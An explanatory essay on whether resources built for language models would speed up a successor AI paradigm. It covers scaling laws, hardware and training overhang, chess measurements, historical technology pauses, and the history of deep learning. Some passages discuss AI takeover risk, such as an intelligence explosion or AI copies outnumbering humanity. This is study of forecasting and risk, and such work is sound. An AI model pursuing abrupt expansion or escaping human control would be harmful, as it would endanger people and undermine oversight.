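# Would the compute, capital and talent built for language models speed up a successor?

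## The argument and its premises

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The technology underpins the vast majority of today's AI investment, according to The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026). Some people expect language models to stop improving before they become dangerous, and take comfort from that. One reply is that the boom in language models will leave behind data centres, chips, researchers, money and AI coding tools, and that a replacement method could use all of these to grow far faster than earlier methods did. Language models were still improving in December 2026, so this reply concerns what would happen if they stopped.

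### Training, scaling and plateaus

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning is the use of this method on networks with many layers. Most leading models now arrange their layers in a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism calculates which parts of the input matter most for interpreting the rest.

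The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, which for text mostly means predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may give it good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human raters or from automatic checks of mathematics or code. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

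Compute here means either computing work, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the capacity to do that work, measured in FLOP per second. Assembling the compute, data and staff for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same survey's estimate.

Scaling means enlarging the model, the data and the compute while keeping the method much the same. OpenAI's GPT-1, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters (roughly, weights). In 2020 researchers found that a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as any of the three inputs grows. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits this regularity with justifying the enormous investment that followed. The curve is a power law. For compute C, it has the form

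L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, for instance, a doubling would take about 3.4% off the loss, and the next doubling would take 3.4% off what remained. Progress along such a curve is predictable, but each step costs twice as much as the one before.

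A plateau is a lasting state in which more compute, data and engineering bring little further gain. Disappointing returns from pre-training alone would not be enough, because gains from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use would have to diminish too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these two sources.

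Language models might also plateau in a looser sense, improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called himself an "LLM plateau-ist" in this sense in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), though in June 2026 he added a note regretting the term. He compares language models to the chess program Stockfish, each version of which crushes the one before but will never take over the world. An industry whose product keeps improving within limits can go on paying for its data centres, but it may not be able to if improvement stops altogether.

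A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, including its learning algorithm, architecture and kind of training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes today's paradigm as pre-training a large base model, post-training it, and then adding compute and supporting software when people use it. A successor here means a paradigm that would replace language models as the main route to more capable AI.

### The comforting inference

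The argument is that language models will stall short of AGI, which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. If so, AGI will need a successor to language models, and because nobody knows what that successor is, AGI and its dangers are far off. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) makes a confident version of this argument in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, claiming that there is "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years and that around three quarters of AI experts do not think scaling up language models will lead to it. Bouchard adds that even if someone discovered a new paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI in that time.

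People who are reassured by a plateau often confuse the claim that AGI will come late with the claim that it will go well. Byrnes complained about this in 2023, citing as one example Sarah Constantin's blog post "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin accepted that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that giving it human values is difficult or perhaps impossible. She disputed only that it would come soon and through scaling language models, which would delay the danger but not reduce it.

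On timing, Byrnes argued in 2023 that the field of AI had looked wildly different ten or twenty years earlier, so another ten or twenty years is enough time for people to invent, refine and scale techniques that do not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain that they discuss language models because that approach currently works. They add that other approaches may soon reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) even if language models do not, because the field is good at getting past obstacles.

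Both replies extrapolate from the ordinary pace of AI research, and neither depends on the data centres built during the boom. The argument from resources has a stronger conclusion, that the next change of paradigm would go faster than the earlier ones.

### Byrnes and Alexander

Byrnes made the more ambitious argument in October 2025, in reply to Bouchard. He imagined someone in 2018 predicting that a paradigm consisting of little more than a paper or two would absorb hundreds of billions of dollars and fill 40,000 papers within seven years. In that time, AI would go from failing an eighth-grade science test to being able to pass PhD qualifying exams in every field. A listener in 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely, but it is roughly what happened.

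On its own, the comparison supports only an estimate with wide error bars. If one method has covered that distance in seven years, anyone who gives the next one less than a 10% chance of doing so should explain why. But Byrnes added that the comparison understates how quickly a new paradigm could develop. He noted that researchers now have dramatically more compute than in 2018, better tools such as PyTorch and JAX (software toolkits for programming neural networks), and "armies of experts on parallelization", which means splitting one calculation across thousands of chips. All of these were bottlenecks in 2018, and he presumes that today's language models would have arrived years earlier without those bottlenecks.

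Sceptics have a fair answer to part of this argument. They argue that seven years of very fast progress in language models did not produce AGI, so the history shows that a paradigm can advance quickly, but not that it will reach AGI. Compute, capital and talent affect how fast a successor would progress, but more chips do not settle whether it would also stall.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues from the five years that passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product to use it. Alexander writes that most of that time went on scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

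Alexander makes a second claim about the search for the new paradigm. Companies have no reason to risk an alternative while scaling language models still works. Once it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which they try out the proposals that they already have lying around. One of these breaks through, and scaling continues from where it left off, at the same rate. (He also estimates, from the ages of the transformer and of deep learning, that the wait for another advance of that size could be a few years.)

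The last part of the claim, that a successor would resume at the same point and the same rate, is the least secure. A successor would have its own relation between compute and performance, so the existing stock of chips guarantees neither. The 2020 work on scaling found separate curves for the transformer and for the LSTM, an older kind of network, and Byrnes concludes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that today's curves are irrelevant to whatever comes next. A successor might begin well below the level at which language models stopped, or quickly surpass it.

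Byrnes's own forecast does not depend on the argument from resources, which he offered to readers who would not accept his stronger view. That view, set out in *Foom & Doom 1*, is that a successor modelled on the brain would need so little compute that one gaming GPU might be enough to train it. If that is right, big data centres hardly matter for training, and the argument from resources is unnecessary. The argument matters most to people who think a successor would need compute on roughly the present scale.

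### Four premises and two conclusions

Neither writer lays the argument out in steps. It seems to need four premises:

1. A shortage of these resources limited the speed of earlier changes of paradigm.
2. A successor could use a large share of what companies have built for language models.
3. The resources would survive the plateau, and their owners would free them for the new use.
4. Someone would find a successor before the resources decayed.

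Each premise can hold for one resource and fail for another. For example, a successor might be able to use the same chips but not need a trillion words of text, and engineers might stay in the field after investors leave.

Alexander's own account gives some reason to qualify the first premise, which is a claim about history. His list of the landmark discoveries behind modern language models includes chatbots and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of post-training in which human raters supply the reward. He dates that entry to 2022, the end of the five years that he says were spent mostly on scaling up. ChatGPT therefore needed at least one more idea as well as more compute. "Most of that time" may still be right, but a large stock of accelerators in 2017 would not have removed the whole delay.

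The second premise concerns carry-over, the share of a resource built for language models that a successor could use. Carry-over could be high because accelerators do general arithmetic and good engineers can learn a new method. But *From AGI to ASI* warns that researchers might have to scale up a new paradigm on a "possibly unsuitable tech stack", meaning chips and software suited to the old paradigm.

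The third premise contains a tension, because the event that is supposed to free the resources is also the one most likely to frighten the people who pay for them. If language models fail badly enough to leave data centres idle, some of the owners may go bankrupt and stop funding research. If the models plateau only in Byrnes's chess-engine sense, the owners stay rich, but their customers keep the accelerators busy. The premise is strongest between these extremes, or where an owner can divert part of a working fleet to an experiment. Such a diversion does not seem far-fetched, since AI companies already divide their compute between serving customers and training new models.

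The fourth premise sets a time limit, because accelerators wear out and go out of date, and teams disperse. If the successor appeared after Alexander's few months of confusion, almost everything would still be in place. If the search took fifteen years, the chips would be long gone, and the argument would have to depend on things that last longer, such as chip factories, power connections and know-how.

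If all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on which part of the delay the resources shorten. The time after a plateau has a discovery phase, which lasts until someone has a successor that works in small experiments, and then a scale-up phase, which lasts until someone trains a system with the largest available resources. The weaker conclusion is that the scale-up phase would be shorter than in the past, and the stronger one is that the discovery phase would be shorter too.

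The two conclusions differ greatly, and only the stronger one casts doubt on the belief that AGI is far off. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery would take fifteen years and scaling up would once have taken five. If existing data centres cut the five years to one, the total falls from twenty years to sixteen. Writers on AI call compute that is already available for a new method an overhang. Someone who took comfort from the plateau would still have most of the delay, but they would have only one year of warning, instead of five, between the first convincing small experiment and a system at full scale.

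The resources on Byrnes's list (compute, software and parallelisation experts) are most directly useful for scaling up. Shortening discovery requires resources that help people have and test ideas. Alexander argues that the field is gaining such resources, because the number of AI researchers has grown at what he calls an unprecedented pace for a scientific field, and growth will become even faster once AI systems can contribute. Byrnes expects much less from AI contributions. He thinks language models will be a helpful research tool, in the same category as PyTorch or Google, and that researchers will get to AGI by playing with toy models. If so, a hundred thousand accelerators would do little to bring the discovery forward.

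The compute, capital and talent built for language models would speed up a successor more if small experiments turn out to be a poor guide to how methods perform at scale. *From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility that people will recognise a new paradigm only once it has reached sufficient scale. Cheap, plentiful compute would then help with discovery as well as scaling up, because companies could try many candidates at a size where the good ones stand out. Someone would still have to pay for large tests of methods that looked unimpressive in small ones.

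### How far back the successor branches off

"New paradigm" covers changes of very different depth, and the second premise is easier to believe for some of these changes than for others. Alexander's landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. He treats the list as an evolutionary tree, in which current chatbots share a recent ancestor with each other and a very distant one with everything else descended from the multi-layer perceptron. Anyone who thinks that AGI needs a new paradigm can then say which landmark they expect to be the most recent common ancestor of AGI and language models.

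If the successor branches off after 2017, it keeps the transformer and changes the training recipe. The landmarks of 2022 and 2024 were changes of this kind, and companies adopted them without replacing their data centres. The carry-over of compute, capital and talent would probably be very high, though many people would not call the result a new paradigm.

A successor that branched off between 2010 and 2017 would be a new architecture within deep learning. Alexander attributes roughly this position to Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, who he says thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but will not be language models. Such a successor would still learn through small corrections to the weights of a deep network, so accelerators, general toolkits such as PyTorch and most of the engineers' skills should transfer. Software tuned closely to the transformer would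 need rewriting.

Other critics would place the break further back. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, an earlier reply to Alexander, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the title question "Probably so". Alexander understands him to expect deep learning combined with something else, which would be a partial break. Byrnes expects a fuller one. He points out that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the engineers' sense and differ from artificial ones in other ways, and he regards the cortex as a different learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. Alexander replies in effect that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, because it is a reasonable way to implement the brain's kind of learning on computer hardware. Experts disagree about whether the differences between brains and deep networks matter, so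 the tree does not show how much would carry over to a successor of Byrnes's kind.

Distance on the tree is also an imperfect guide to carry-over, because a small change in the training recipe can require different machines. Training a language model takes a few hundred thousand weight updates, each made after the accelerators process a large batch of examples in parallel. In *hardware hedging*, the essayist Gwern imagines training with millions or billions of updates, each on a handful of examples or even one, where every step has to wait for the one before. The network could still be a transformer, but the work would no longer spread well across a hundred thousand chips, and the best machine for it would look more like a traditional scientific supercomputer than a present-day GPU data centre. Conversely, a method only distantly related to language models could run well on existing accelerators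 if its arithmetic splits into many operations that the chips can do at once.

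## What "overhang" means and whether other technologies show it

The idea that spare hardware could make a late breakthrough abrupt is older than language models. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), a conference paper about a forecast by several prominent AI researchers. The researchers predicted that computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, that cheap hardware of that kind would lead to human-level software within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, since people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program a mind.

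Sandberg's own summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), considers what follows if the critics are right. (A "singularity" here is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.) If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as hardware allows, on one of the largest machines researchers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so further growth will have to wait for new hardware. If the software is hard to write, hardware will improve for decades before anyone succeeds in writing it. By then the world will have far more computing power than one such AI needs, and the AI's makers can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both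 late and smooth.

If software progress is slow, AGI will arrive later but also more abruptly, which makes a plateau less reassuring. Sandberg fully accepted the delay because he thought AI research had serial bottlenecks. The necessary inventions are rare, each experiment has to finish before the next can build on it, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. His point about hardware is now dated, since language models went on to improve quite predictably with compute. His point about serial work is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the claim that a large stock of resources would shorten the discovery phase.

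By 2014 the term had reached a wider audience. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a "computing overhang" in which people copy human-level AIs across so much cheap hardware that the AIs soon outnumber humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller account the same year in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence as

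rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An overhang is a reason to expect low recalcitrance. Besides hardware, Bostrom considers a content overhang, meaning a store of ready-made material such as the internet that a system could absorb once it could read well, and an algorithm overhang of ready-made improvements to its methods, which he thinks less likely. He also considers the case closest to a successor, in which one key insight eludes programmers for a long time. When they find it, the AI might leap from below human level to far above it.

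According to Bostrom, the hardware helps a project more if the project used little of it before. A program that runs on one PC could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand.

Readers quickly raised a good objection. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 online reading group on the book, one participant asked why anyone would build a human-level AI that reads at enormous speed but has not already read most of the internet. The same applies to hardware. If it is cheap and useful, developers will have bought plenty of it before reaching human level, leaving no surplus. Another participant answered that the right algorithm might differ so much from earlier ones that it does not work at all until it suddenly does, but admitted that this only shifts the problem to explaining the sudden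 success.

A plateau in language models would remove about half of the difficulty. It would explain why there was a large stock of chips the new method had never used, since companies had bought them for language models, but not why the method would quickly go from useless to powerful once it got them. The objection about content still mostly applies, because developers already train language models on much of the internet and would presumably give a successor the same text early on, if it could use text.

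### Many copies, bigger training runs, or catching up

Early writers on overhang were mostly concerned with running an AI that already existed. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software for them exists. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably a great many. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

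This is a deployment overhang, and neural networks produce one almost automatically, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. A reader commenting at AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could then run about 1,250 copies. The gap widens as models grow. By the same reader's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train, because it also needs about three times as much data, but only three times as much to run. The chips used to train that larger model could then run about 3,750 copies of it.

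More recent writers usually have training in mind. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from September 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman defined an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were free to do so, especially by scaling up training compute. This is close to a training overhang, in which existing compute is far larger than a new method has yet used. Its size is easy to express. Let C be the compute in the method's largest run so far, M the compute that existing machines could supply for one run, and g the factor by which runs would otherwise grow each year. The existing machines then save at most

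log(M / C) / log(g)

years of growth. If M were 100,000 times C and runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the saving would be a little over eight years. If M were only ten times C, it would be about a year and eight months. (These are illustrative numbers.) The real saving would be smaller, since engineers need time to make a method work at each new size.

The word "overhang" also comes up in debates about whether AI progress would catch up after a pause. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models. In one, developers rejoin an underlying curve of progress when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the pause delays everything by its own length. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

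"Overhang" has so many meanings that people easily misunderstand each other. In the discussion of *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman reported that he had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he did not think was a useful concept. A reply proposed a more specific meaning, the possibility that the field is one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs to date.

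The argument about a successor depends on a training overhang, which would shorten the scale-up phase. This requires the successor's early experiments to be small compared with the machines that language models leave behind, but the insight need not be easy to find, and AGI need not be cheap. A deployment overhang would add to the consequences once a powerful successor existed, but a company could have enough spare chips to run thousands of copies and still take ten years to train the first one.

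Catch-up growth is a much stronger claim, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A successor could scale up quickly and still leave the world years behind where it would have been if language models had kept improving. Alexander forecast that scaling would continue from where it left off, at the same rate, which matches the model in which nobody catches up and the time spent in confusion is lost.

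### Modern chess programs on old computers

The best-known attempt to measure an overhang uses chess, which has a long record of computer play and a precise scale of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how much hardware a computer would have needed to play that well with better software.

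The software was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical programs, which play by searching through possible continuations. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of the program and a series of older ones, varying how many positions Stockfish could search to get a rating for each amount of searching. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert these amounts into processor speeds, and the speeds into the years when such processors went on sale. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, at 68 million instructions per second, and an Intel 486 chip from 1994 manages about 70 million. With this software, an ordinary desktop computer could apparently have matched Kasparov three years before the supercomputer did.

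People still repeat the 1994 date, but hippke corrected it a year after the original post. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) uses measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish searches on real old PCs, instead of inferring this from general processor speed. It estimates that Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. The PC programs of the time reached that level in about 2006, so the hardware was good enough at most about ten years before the software was. The older method had implied a gap of about fifteen years. The new dates are still rough, because hippke puts the error in matching speeds to years before 2000 at a factor of a few. Hippke also admitted in the comments on the original post that the test had given Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, but a programmer who adapted Stockfish to the old machines could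 probably have made it faster.

The main finding still holds that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of hundreds. Home computers in 1997 were powerful enough to play chess at world-champion level, but nobody knew how to program them to do it. Anyone who estimated the necessary hardware from Deep Blue would have enormously overestimated it. Estimating a successor's needs from the size of today's language models could be the same mistake.

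Chess had surplus hardware in 1997 but no sudden jump in performance. Programmers took about nine years to exploit that hardware on PCs because better algorithms came as a long series of small improvements. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress since the first published program in 1951 as fairly regular. An overhang produces an abrupt gain only if the missing software arrives more or less all at once, and the chess measurement gives no reason to expect that.

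Programmers also probably could not have written Stockfish 8 in 1997. Its developers test their changes by having the program play thousands of very fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of the time. Some of the apparent overhang may therefore be hindsight, because an algorithm that runs on old hardware can still require newer hardware to discover. This supports the idea that plentiful compute would help people find a successor, at least if the search consists of many small tests.

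Hippke also measured the compute for playing, whereas the successor argument is mainly about training. Stockfish 8 has no neural network to train. Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, reached about 3,000 points on a Pentium 200 in the same tests, but it needed roughly twice as much compute as Stockfish for that rating, and someone would first have had to train its network on modern machines. Hippke warned that if AGI depends on a new type of chip, the vast stock of older chips may be useless for it.

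In the detailed 2021 results, hippke started Stockfish at 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved the amount of searching. Stockfish lost only 325 points in total when its search was cut by a factor of 128, but it lost 175 more at the next halving and 335 at the last one. Extra compute therefore helps a program much more when it has very little than when it already has plenty. A successor would gain most from idle data centres if it had very little compute before it got them. Chess may exaggerate the effect, since strong programs have less and less room to improve, and different programs level off at different points.

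In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reversed the experiment by giving an old program more compute. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. A good home processor had become only about eight times faster in those years. Hippke concluded that better algorithms accounted for 50–70% of the gain in strength and faster hardware for the rest, although the tests covered only games of 30 seconds or less. A large increase in compute can therefore make up for eight years of better algorithms, but only while the old method still improves with more compute, which a method on a plateau by definition does not.

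### Pauses and catch-up in other technologies

Chess is a single case, and it never had a pause. The broadest search for a pause followed by rapid growth is Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 survey for AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger concluded that there were none.

Heninger asked what would follow a temporary ban on AI progress. The worry is that chips would keep improving during the ban, so that developers could train much larger systems the moment it ended. He therefore looked for other technologies whose development had stopped while an important input, such as engines for vehicles, kept improving. He used the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and production over time, and 21 case studies from AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological progress, most of which track record performance. He searched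 several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth that returned to the trend. Where he found this pattern, he looked into the cause. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

The nearest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war took over industrial capacity. A new record came in 1947, but significant progress did not resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Jet engines had matured in the meantime for use in aircraft. The record rose extremely fast over the next two years, though not quite enough to reach the 1920–1940 trend, and then progress paused again. This was the only case Heninger found in which growth was faster after an outside interruption than before it, and he notes that few people had much at stake in the record. Even the most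 expensive cars built for it cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. Had more been at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made the jump more gradual.

His other examples are weaker. During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, American industry became much more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol, so one might expect alcohol to have been cheap after repeal. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs collapsed. For nuclear power, his evidence is what people expect. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs to about a tenth of today's, which would only return them to the level of the 1960s. They do not claim that costs would fall to where the earlier trend would have taken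 them by now.

Most of the other graphs looked even less like an overhang. Many had no clear trend, and many showed pauses with similar or slower growth afterwards. Sudden jumps were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause. Heninger suggests several reasons, including that bans rarely end cleanly and that money and talent leave a stalled field. He also doubts that inputs keep improving when a major customer stops buying. Makers of fast cars buy almost no jet engines, so their long pause did not slow engine development, but AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs.

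That last reason is a weaker objection to the successor argument than to the worry about a ban. A ban produces an overhang only if chips improve while it lasts, whereas the successor argument relies on data centres that companies have already built. Even if orders for new chips collapsed, those data centres would still be available, at least until their existing chips wore out.

More fundamentally, Heninger deliberately excluded the kind of pause that matters here, counting only interruptions from outside, such as wars and regulations. If AI progress stopped because it had become technically hard, and a new paradigm then grew rapidly, he would consider that "a different concern" from an overhang due to policy. His "No" therefore doesn't apply to what follows a technical plateau. In explaining the exclusion, he describes two technologies that sped up after stalling for internal reasons.

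Optical cables were the closest match to the shape he was looking for. Engineers measure them by data rate multiplied by the distance a signal can travel. That figure rose along a clear trend, paused, and then grew fast enough to rejoin the trend, which continued for at least another decade. The trend was a series of S-curves, one for each generation of cable design. Each curve starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens as the design reaches its limits. Most new generations needed one significant change, but the fourth needed three at the same time, so it took longer to arrive and brought a bigger gain.

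Particle accelerators followed a similar course. Their record collision energy rose in three S-curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Growth slowed each time as existing designs gave diminishing returns, and new designs sped it up again.

These two cases are good evidence against the most reassuring interpretation of a plateau, that progress will stay slow once one design fails. They are much weaker evidence that resources built up under an old design make its replacement grow faster. Heninger explains both histories by the designs themselves. The fourth generation of cables would count as a training overhang only if it grew quickly because earlier generations had left behind factories, trained engineers or money, and his account doesn't address whether this happened. The need to make three changes at once is enough to explain both the delay before the fourth generation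 and its fast growth.

Heninger also mentions cables and accelerators because they resembled his pattern. He did not count the technologies that reached their limits and stayed there, or that improved only slowly after getting a new design, so his two examples can't show how likely the pattern is. A surge of resources may not speed up progress, either. *Superintelligence 6* compares rich countries' funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how the technologies improved. It reports surprisingly little relationship, though only from a quick look at the graphs.

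One reader of Heninger's survey suggested that AI might be an exception. In many technologies the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so a stock of inputs helps little. In AI the bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper regardless. This seems right for language models during their years of steady scaling. But a plateau would mean that compute was no longer the bottleneck, and it would become the bottleneck again only after someone found a method that could use more of it.

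The land speed record is the closest of these cases to the mechanism that the successor argument describes, although a war caused the pause. Another industry had paid for a powerful new engine, and record-breakers took it over nearly complete. They had to wait for it because the military at first kept jet engines for its own aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. The first jet-powered record came in 1963.

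## How long earlier changes of method in AI took

In a close parallel to the jet-powered car, the network that made deep learning dominant ran on chips that Nvidia had designed for video games, so gamers had already paid for much of the chips' development. This fits the first premise of the successor argument, that a shortage of resources held back earlier changes of method. Two later changes provide further tests of the premise: the switch from older language networks to the transformer, and the spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning from late 2024.

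### From backpropagation to AlexNet

According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (Transformer here is a news site, not the architecture), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write rules by hand. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, for example, and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. (Rule-based AI later had a hardware boom of its own, in the specialised computers called Lisp machines, which ended in a collapse.)

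Training a network with several layers requires calculating how much each weight contributed to the final error. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970 without neural networks in mind, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known as a training method in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had shown that the method worked on a narrow task by training a network to read handwritten postcodes.

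It took another 23 years to become dominant. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about two years nearly all serious entrants used the same approach. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards and used an estimated 5 × 10^17 FLOP, according to OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, would have needed more than eight years to do the same work, even at its peak speed.

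Money had little to do with the last part of the delay, since each card sold for about $500 at release. But no research budget could have bought an equivalent machine in 1990. Researchers couldn't easily use Nvidia's graphics chips for anything but graphics until 2007, when the company opened them to general programming.

Besides faster chips, AlexNet needed a large collection of labelled photographs, which nobody could have assembled in 1989. It learned from about 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009 after gathering pictures from the web and paying people online to label them. The network also used recent techniques for training many layers, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples. Still, AlexNet's inventors wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough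 to improve their results, and this proved correct over the next few years.

Hardware and data probably limited progress for most of this period, and ideas for less of it. Deep learning is therefore good evidence for the premise. But the kind of chip it needed did not yet exist, which is a more severe shortage than a lack of access to existing machines.

### From the LSTM to ChatGPT

Before 2017 the leading network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It processes a passage one word at a time and updates its memory after each word. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so many processors cannot usefully share the work on a single passage. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs much better.

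The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation and trained every model on one machine with eight GPUs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated that training all the models in their paper, including variants trained only for comparison, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 80 times AlexNet's figure but still tiny for a company of Google's size. Sutskever has since used both AlexNet and the transformer to argue that decisive research needs little compute.

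The transformer took only about two years to replace the LSTM, because researchers could run it on the GPUs they already had. OpenAI built GPT-1 on the transformer within a year, and Google was using one in its search engine by late 2019.

Getting from there to a system that changed the industry took longer, and Alexander attributes this period mostly to scaling up. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives the model's training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 8,000 times the total for the 2017 experiments. Compute therefore grew about twentyfold a year for three years. Training GPT-3 on the original eight-GPU machine would have taken more than a century.

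Big enough machines already existed in 2017, so a shortage of hardware doesn't fully explain this. *AI and Compute* estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented that October, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of what GPT-3 would need. DeepMind and the transformer's inventors had the same parent company, which was therefore already paying to train a Go program on nearly the scale of GPT-3.

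Google spent its compute this way because it expected a different method to work. *Transformer* describes the company as fully committed to reinforcement learning before 2017, and credits OpenAI, not Google, with working out how to scale transformers and sell the result. Few people had a strong reason to spend millions of dollars on predicting text until GPT-2 and the scaling curves of 2020 gave them one.

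Engineering was also a bottleneck, which is what Byrnes has in mind when he mentions experts on parallelisation. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play against itself, and separate chips can play separate games, but the chips that train one large language model have to exchange results constantly. ZeRO, a technique from 2020, helped make this practical by dividing the memory needed for training among many GPUs. Barnett estimates that the ZeRO experiments used a negligible number of operations in total but ran on hardware with a capacity of 50,000 trillion operations per second, nearly 600 times that of the transformer's machine. Engineers needed a large cluster only briefly, but they could not have tested ZeRO properly without one. This is good evidence that big machines speed up the engineering side of a new method, and some of the results could carry over to a successor.

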